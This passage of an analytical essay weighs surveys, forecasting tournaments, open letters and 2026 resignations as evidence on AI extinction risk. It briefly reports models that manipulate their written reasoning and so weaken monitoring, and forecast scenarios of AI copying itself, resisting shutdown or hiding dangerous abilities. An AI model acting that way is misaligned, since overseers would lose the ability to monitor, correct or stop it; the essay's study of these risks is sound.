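The 35 people in the third row are harder to understand, because they see about a one-in-seven chance that AI leads to something like extinction but worry more about fraud or unemployment. People rarely rank their worries by expected loss, which would put extinction far ahead. Most drivers know that a crash could kill them, but if asked what worried them most about their car, many would mention the cost of repairs. Crime and lost jobs are also more immediate, and a researcher may have some idea of what to do about them.

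A less flattering explanation is that these people don't really believe their own 15%. The UCL result gives some support to the idea that researchers choose percentages carelessly, because people who sincerely believed in a one-in-seven chance of disaster would probably think of it more often. Differences between the two samples could also play a part, but they aren't needed to explain the pattern, since AI Impacts' own respondents worried most about false information when they rated a list of problems. To find out whether people discount the danger or never believed in it, a pollster would have to ask the same researchers both questions, and could then ask those who gave a high probability but named another worry to explain their answers.

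The UCL question is closer to a crude measure of priorities than to a measure of probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks", but that figure excludes anyone who ranked extinction a close second. They also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as potential superintelligence. That conclusion is in some tension with their finding that 51% agreed AGI was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. However, they left AGI undefined, and, as Tech Brew (2025) noted, they did not ask when it might arrive, so some of the 51% may have had a very distant future in mind. A researcher can also worry most about misinformation today and still expect machines to match people eventually.

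### Two objections to two surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They draw on work by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read AI Impacts' survey and declined to take part because many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

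The complaint about diversity applies to headlines that report only the median, and much less to the survey itself, whose published answers show how widely researchers disagree. But answers to an open question don't show how strongly each researcher feels. Someone deeply worried about bias is counted the same as someone who wrote "bias" only to fill in the box.

The point about privileged access is stronger. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at predicting what AI will do to the world. But if researchers cannot foresee a catastrophe, their lack of worry about one is no more informative than their 5%. Karanam seems to accept this, and says the answers are valuable as a record of how people close to the technology see its risks, not as predictions. On that reading, the 3% is evidence about researchers' concerns and has almost no bearing on whether superintelligence would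 be dangerous.

The other objection concerns who took part. O'Donovan and colleagues refer readers to Katja Grace's FAQ for AI Impacts for a response about the methods of both surveys. But their survey has less protection against non-response bias than Grace's, judged by the precautions she cites in defending her own. The UCL team did not pay participants, and their paper reports no comparison between people who replied and people who did not. Only 70% of those who started the UCL survey finished it, compared with 95% of those who answered anything in Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues describe their approach as "purposive, convenience sampling", meaning that they sought a relevant group they could easily reach, and they assume some self-selection.

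Anyone who dismisses the 5% because 85% of the researchers invited did not answer has even more reason to dismiss the 3%, since 92% of the people UCL invited never started the survey. The true share could easily be 2% or 6%. The finding that existential risk is the top worry of only a minority is much less likely to be wrong. For it to be the top worry of even a quarter of everyone invited, it would have to be the top worry of about 26% of those who wrote nothing, nearly eight times the share among those who wrote something.

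Like Grace's group, the UCL team had views on the subject before they began. Jack Stilgoe, a critic of the focus on distant dangers, is one of the paper's five authors, and Karanam says the language of existential risk grew out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology". Prior views matter more when people decide by hand which answers count as existential risk. But the team published a table of their categories, with a real answer for nearly every one, so readers can see how they sorted the answers. They also reported a result that went against their own hypothesis that researchers would differ markedly from the public.

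### Researchers and the public

Researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public, but the two groups fear many of the same things. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public a similar question in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Both groups picked the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less contact between people.

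The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from Britain. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

The 87% includes people who believe that very large benefits only just make up for very large risks, so it doesn't show that researchers think AI is safe. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and two co-authors, published in October 2025, suggests that many hold a view of this kind. Bao's team used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group of scientists, at 41%, was "ambivalent" and saw both high risks and high benefits. Among the public, 21% fell into that group. Scientists were more likely than the public to be plainly positive (21% against 4%) and less likely to be sceptical (10% against 25%).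 The response rate was about 8%, so Bao's survey has the same weakness as UCL's.

The Pew Research Center found a similar gap in optimism between the American public and 1,013 people it called AI experts, but both groups wanted more regulation. In the UCL survey, two thirds of respondents said that people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects on the world, and only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images.

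Researchers at companies were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks and to name hype as their main concern. But Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk, so an employer's interest in playing down the danger does not seem to explain why that share was so low.

### Opinions from before 2026

The UCL paper appeared in March 2026, but its respondents wrote their answers in mid-2024, before OpenAI released its first "thinking" model. Pew also questioned its experts in 2024. Both surveys, and Bao's, came before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the warnings from Anthropic's staff that September.

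AAAI's survey, from early 2025, has probably aged worst. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues approve of the survey because it asked scientists to reflect on their own field instead of making predictions, but answering this question meant making a prediction, in words rather than percentages. When asked to choose between goals, 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

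AI has advanced a long way since then. Conitzer writes that recursive self-improvement was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but now seems plausible because of what AI can do in programming, mathematics and research, and because it can work coherently for long periods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for August 2026, in which AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the company's research and development work. This doesn't prove the 76% wrong, since much of the progress may have come from new methods and not from scale alone, and AGI may need further ideas. But AAAI's respondents gave their answers nearly two years ago, and a journalist who quotes the figure as current opinion is assuming that their views haven't changed.

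Very little evidence about researchers' opinions dates from 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some of them doubted that anyone could define a useful "red line" at which such work would have to stop. A sample of 25 can show what arguments researchers make, but it is too small to show how common those arguments are.

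The survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 could be far more important. More than half of the researchers in it favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI, which Sandle presents as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners. However, searches of news sites and preprint servers in early December did not find the original report, so the sample, response rate and exact wording remain unknown.

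Earlier surveys asked questions too different to establish a trend, although the result looks like part of one. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the UCL survey of 2024, according to Tech Brew, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. But a person can reject "as quickly as possible" and be happy with the present speed, and slowing AI down is a much milder step than stopping it.

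If the 2026 survey used the same sampling method as AI Impacts and asked a similar question, support for a slower pace has risen by more than fifteen percentage points in three years, the largest change of opinion on this subject yet measured among AI researchers. If it invited people who had already signed open letters about AI risk, a bare majority would be surprisingly low. It also matters whether respondents answered before or after Coxon resigned on 8 September, because a majority that formed that week, when warnings were loudest, might not last.

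## Whether machine learning researchers, safety specialists or forecasters judge the risk best

Machine learning researchers know how to build systems that learn, and safety specialists have thought about how such systems might escape human control. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics up to two years ahead. All three groups can claim some expertise on AI risk, but their typical estimates of it range from well under 1% to 25%.

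### From 0.38% to 25%

The 25% comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 of them allowed publication of their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The lower figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives separate medians for the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters.

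| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 29 AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% |

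AI Impacts' median of 5%, from machine learning researchers, falls between the summit's figure and the tournament's.

The summit's question was much broader than the tournament's. Someone who gives 3% to extinction by AI, 2% to extinction from other causes and 15% to people surviving but losing control would answer 3% in the tournament and 20% at the summit. At least one attendee held a similar view, putting extinction below 10% but seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The summit's organisers did not ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the difference between the questions.

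The gap between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters might be due to who joined and who stayed. Wording cannot explain it, because both groups answered the same question. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers quoting the full report point out that 42% of the tournament's experts, from all fields, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members treat AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

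Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described biases in the other direction in a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were too small to be interesting, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

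Selection effects are most obvious at the summit, because few people who think AI is harmless work on preventing it from destroying humanity, and fewer still are invited to a meeting about it. The attendees may still be right. Specialists in a rare disease also rate its importance higher than other doctors do, and they know more about it. But the attendees' 25% estimate is not independent evidence that their field is important.

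### Unfamiliar or unpersuaded?

Severin Field studied the reasons for such disagreements in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew various technical terms.

Respondents' opinions formed two clusters. Those in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and to think researchers should be concerned. Many respondents held a mix of these views. In the paper's table, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about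 catastrophic risks (78% in the abstract), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these shares add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

The differences between professions look dramatic. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
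|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study, so their answers cannot represent the profession. Their averages may be based on only seven people, because the group's average on each of the nine statements matches a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example).

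In Field's survey, only 21% of the experts said they knew well or fairly well what instrumental convergence is, a central idea in the case for catastrophe. The abstract wrongly gives this as the share who "had heard of" the concept, and that version is the paper's best-known finding. The paper also reports that 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more. At least 37% therefore knew a little about it, and the share who had heard of it must be higher.

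The corrected figures still show that many AI experts have read little about AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

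The opposite explanation is that concern comes first and leads people to study the subject. Safety researchers, for example, know the terms because they chose the job. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed that people can always turn an AI off, because a single "agree" would have pushed their average above 1.29. If all seven were familiar with scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed among those familiar with the term from 15% to about 21%. That is still half of the 41%, but the remaining group would include other people who had read about safety because it already worried them.

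Other results in the paper also suggest that ignorance isn't the main explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, such as one by Stuart Russell on alignment, their views barely changed. This is a weak test, though, because the reading took less than five minutes, which is too little time to learn a field.

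### Inside and outside the companies

Machine learning researchers also disagree among themselves about where AI is heading. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, more than the 14 reported in the later paper on comprehension audits. Such counts are rough because one author developed the categories alone and an AI model did part of the sorting.

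Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to AI that does research by itself. University researchers more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, though one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work.

Participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. Some also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which a person who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot.

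Outsiders should give company researchers more weight on what AI will soon be able to do if first-hand experience is the main cause of the split, and less if the main cause is recruitment or money. The interviews do not show which cause matters most, and they compare only seven current company researchers with nine academics. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, industry and academic researchers gave the same median risk, so the split seems to be more about the speed of AI progress than its danger. The split may also grow, because half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, so academics could not examine them.

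### Four months of argument

The 2022 tournament tested whether people who disagree about the risk would converge if they had time, money and each other's arguments. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other subjects. Participants made forecasts in private, then discussed them in teams. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

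Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because the forecasts cannot be checked for decades. For questions beyond 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were closest scored best. The best scorers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth of their group, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the AI experts.

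The method scores people on how well they predict other people's opinions, not the future, so if a whole group is wrong, whoever best predicts its mistake scores highest. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' opinions.

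The discussions did little to change the forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about one exchange in which an expert relied on a risk estimate from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust "one random philosopher's beliefs". Between the private forecasts and the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubted that persuasion had caused even this much movement, since the news had also changed during those months.

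*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. It reports that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimation is a mistake, but the pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

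Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters'. The starting figures differ slightly from the tournament's because fewer people answered the survey.

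### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more time. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The two sides read, forecast and argued for eight weeks, partly on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

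They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which people lived comfortably under the permanent rule of machines.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk was getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. This is better evidence than Field's reading test that ignorance doesn't explain the disagreement, at least among people willing to spend weeks on the question.

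The disagreement was largely about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a 50% fall in population. But they differed widely when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

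These dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group reasoned from the many animal species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. History supports both starting points, but neither group could show that its comparison was the right one for AI.

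The two sides disagreed less about what to do. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. In the earlier tournament, Hadshar's co-authors asked experts and superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity, and both groups put AI first. A government may therefore not need to know which group is right to decide whether to fund more research on AI risk, though it probably would need to know before deciding on a ban.

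### Who had been right by 2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gave the first results, for 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the existing trend.

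The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate, though both groups had expected slower progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
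| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' shows how strongly this favours the experts. The ratio is nearly four to one for the Olympiad, and multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to one. But multiplying them treats the outcomes as unrelated, when all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as one surprise, the average probabilities (24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters) favour the experts by only about 2.5 to one.

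Experts also predicted faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may expect too much of new technology in general, which would have looked like insight when AI happened to advance quickly.

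The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The results therefore give a reason to trust AI experts more than superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but no good reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

### A larger panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI is still only a capable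 assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out any others, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. The 30 AI experts in the 2022 tournament, which used the same threshold, put it at 12% without any assumption about rapid progress. The difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because it could come entirely from a change in who counts as an expert. The panel includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament drew heavily on effective altruists.

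Experts gave a median probability of 62% to a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters evidently think AI is likely to cause serious harm. In 2022 they doubted that such harm would lead to human extinction, and some argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

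The panel answered before the Hugging Face attack in July and the resignations and warnings of September. Panellists are asked some questions more than once, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first such repeat, on AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating the catastrophe questions would show whether the events of July and September changed the panellists' estimates, and by how much. No other survey of AI risk has yet tracked changes in the same people's estimates on this scale.

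### A record worth trusting

Extinction itself cannot be used to test which group judges the risk best. Suppose the true chance of extinction by AI in a century is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, rather than 3%. It would take about 250 centuries like this one to gather evidence favouring the superforecasters by 100 to one. A useful track record has to come from smaller events that happen often enough to count and on which the groups clearly disagree.

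If experts gave 30% to each of a series of events and superforecasters gave 10%, the answers to 30 to 40 unrelated questions would usually be enough to favour one group by 100 to one. The questions would need to cover the steps of the catastrophe argument as well as test scores. Examples include whether an AI copies itself to outside computers and resists removal, whether a company finds that a model has hidden a dangerous ability, and whether a government stops a release after a warning. Safety specialists like those at the summit would have to answer the same questions as everyone else, because a single figure for 2100 gives them no track record.

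The exact wording of a forecasting question also matters. In the panel's ninth wave, which closed on 10 June 2026, panellists estimated when a major government would restrict a release on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

The 2023 project came close to such a test. Its participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%, and said that if it happened their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The small rogue operations that METR considered plausible in early 2026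 would meet part of this description, so the sceptics' 1% now looks too low.

Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to this question would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. A good forecasting record by 2030 would show who understands the AI of the 2020s, but it would be much weaker evidence of who is right about 2100. A sceptic who expects AI to overtake humanity in 2450 and a specialist who expects it in 2045 could make the same correct forecasts for 2030.

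## What signed statements and resignations show

Unlike survey respondents, whom researchers choose, people who sign an open letter or resign in public come forward on their own. Some of them give up a good job or annoy a powerful employer by doing so, which is a reason to listen to them. But nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree.

### Four statements

Since 2023, four public statements about advanced AI have each attracted hundreds of signatures or more. Their signers agreed to quite different things, and none of the statements includes a probability.

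| Statement | What signers agree to | Which proposition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Priority, and by implication possibility |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | Policy |
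| Statement by AI company employees, July 2026 | AI may outrun human control, and the US government should support work on tools for slowing it | Possibility (of losing control) and a mild policy |
| Statement against Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic is not a safe AI company | None of them directly |

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its web page explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts shared the concern. They were trying to show that worried experts exist, not to count them.

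Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Three more of Anthropic's founders signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, mentions signatures from executives at Microsoft and Google "but notably not Meta". LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign.

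The October 2025 call asked for far more than the 2023 statement. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed it, and so did people with no background in AI, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The company heads who signed in 2023 had not signed the new call when it came out. This is consistent with their earlier position, since someone can consider the risk a priority without supporting a particular policy.

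AI company employees published the third statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. They warn of "a real risk" of AI improving faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they do not mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

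One version of the site showed 1,171 signers, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 by 29 July. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, but also a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive, so it would be wrong to call them "1,171 AI researchers".

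Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the twenty names that the site shows first. A missing name is usually poor evidence of disagreement, because few people announce that they have declined to sign something. In a comment beside her signature, Stephanie Chan, a scientist at Google, lists Hassabis among the leaders who have publicly supported the ability to slow down.

The Center for AI Safety also organised the fourth statement, which attacked some of the people who had signed its first. It published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a coalition of safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists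 (people who want AI built as fast as possible).

Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, signed alongside the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon. Gary Marcus also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey. Hinton and Bengio were not on the launch list, and neither seems to have explained why. There were about 430 signers by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Someone who thinks AI has no chance of causing extinction could sign because they believe no company should have so much power, so these names should not be added to a tally of people who fear extinction.

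### September 2026

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist published the essay *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers grow AI more than they design it. He also reports that OpenAI's main way of checking on its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, is becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating what they do write.

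Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments to coordinate. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. He thought the best argument for continuing to move quickly was that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. He gave no probability of a catastrophe and did not mention extinction.

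Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X two days later. Some accounts give the date as 9 September, and Zeteo reproduces one of his posts time-stamped 12:04 that morning. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing what his colleagues think, and he gave a time frame but no probability.

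His complaint about the companies was narrower than "gambling with our lives" suggests. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later.

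Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, backed Coxon within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, then quoted Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman soon agreed. On 14 September, a former Google DeepMind employee also warned that AI could "kill all humans", according to CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

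Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in a video for the non-profit Palisade Research. Reuters described the project on 29 September in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In October, Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, gave the highest figure, as reported in EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

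| Who | Event | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | ">10%" | "within the next decade" |
| Marks | "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | "could happen" | "in the next few years" |
| Christiano | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "meaningful risk" | "in the very near term" |
| Nanda | Human extinction | At least 10% | Not given |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | One in three | Within 10 years |

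Only Hubinger and Turner gave both a number and a date. Nanda's 10% has no date and may cover the whole future, so it could be a much milder claim than Hubinger's. A constant 10% risk per decade would add up to about 65% over a century. Hubinger may well think that most of the danger falls around the arrival of superintelligence, in which case the total would be much lower. But even if all the risk fell in the first ten years, his figure would be at least twice the 5% that the median AI Impacts respondent gave for a hundred years. About four in ten of those respondents gave 10% or more for the century, so Hubinger's number is fairly ordinary, and he probably stands out because of his deadline.

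Coxon's deadline is even closer. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave only a 1% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. "Could kill us all" does not strictly contradict this estimate, because people can use "could" for a 1% chance as well as a 50% one.

### Researchers and engineers who objected

LeCun, Jordan and Marcus all rejected the September warnings. The computer scientist Cal Newport was shocked less by Coxon than by the senior colleagues who agreed with him. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, a reminder that seeing unreleased models does not make someone good at predicting what comes next. But one engineer's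 mistake is weak evidence about the whole industry's track record.

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds computing systems for AI, objects to the number in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He argues that journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and take it for an expert estimate. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he says that no track record supports such a figure. He also endorses a post by another engineer, Bryan Cantrill, who thought it irresponsible of technologists to spread such fear.

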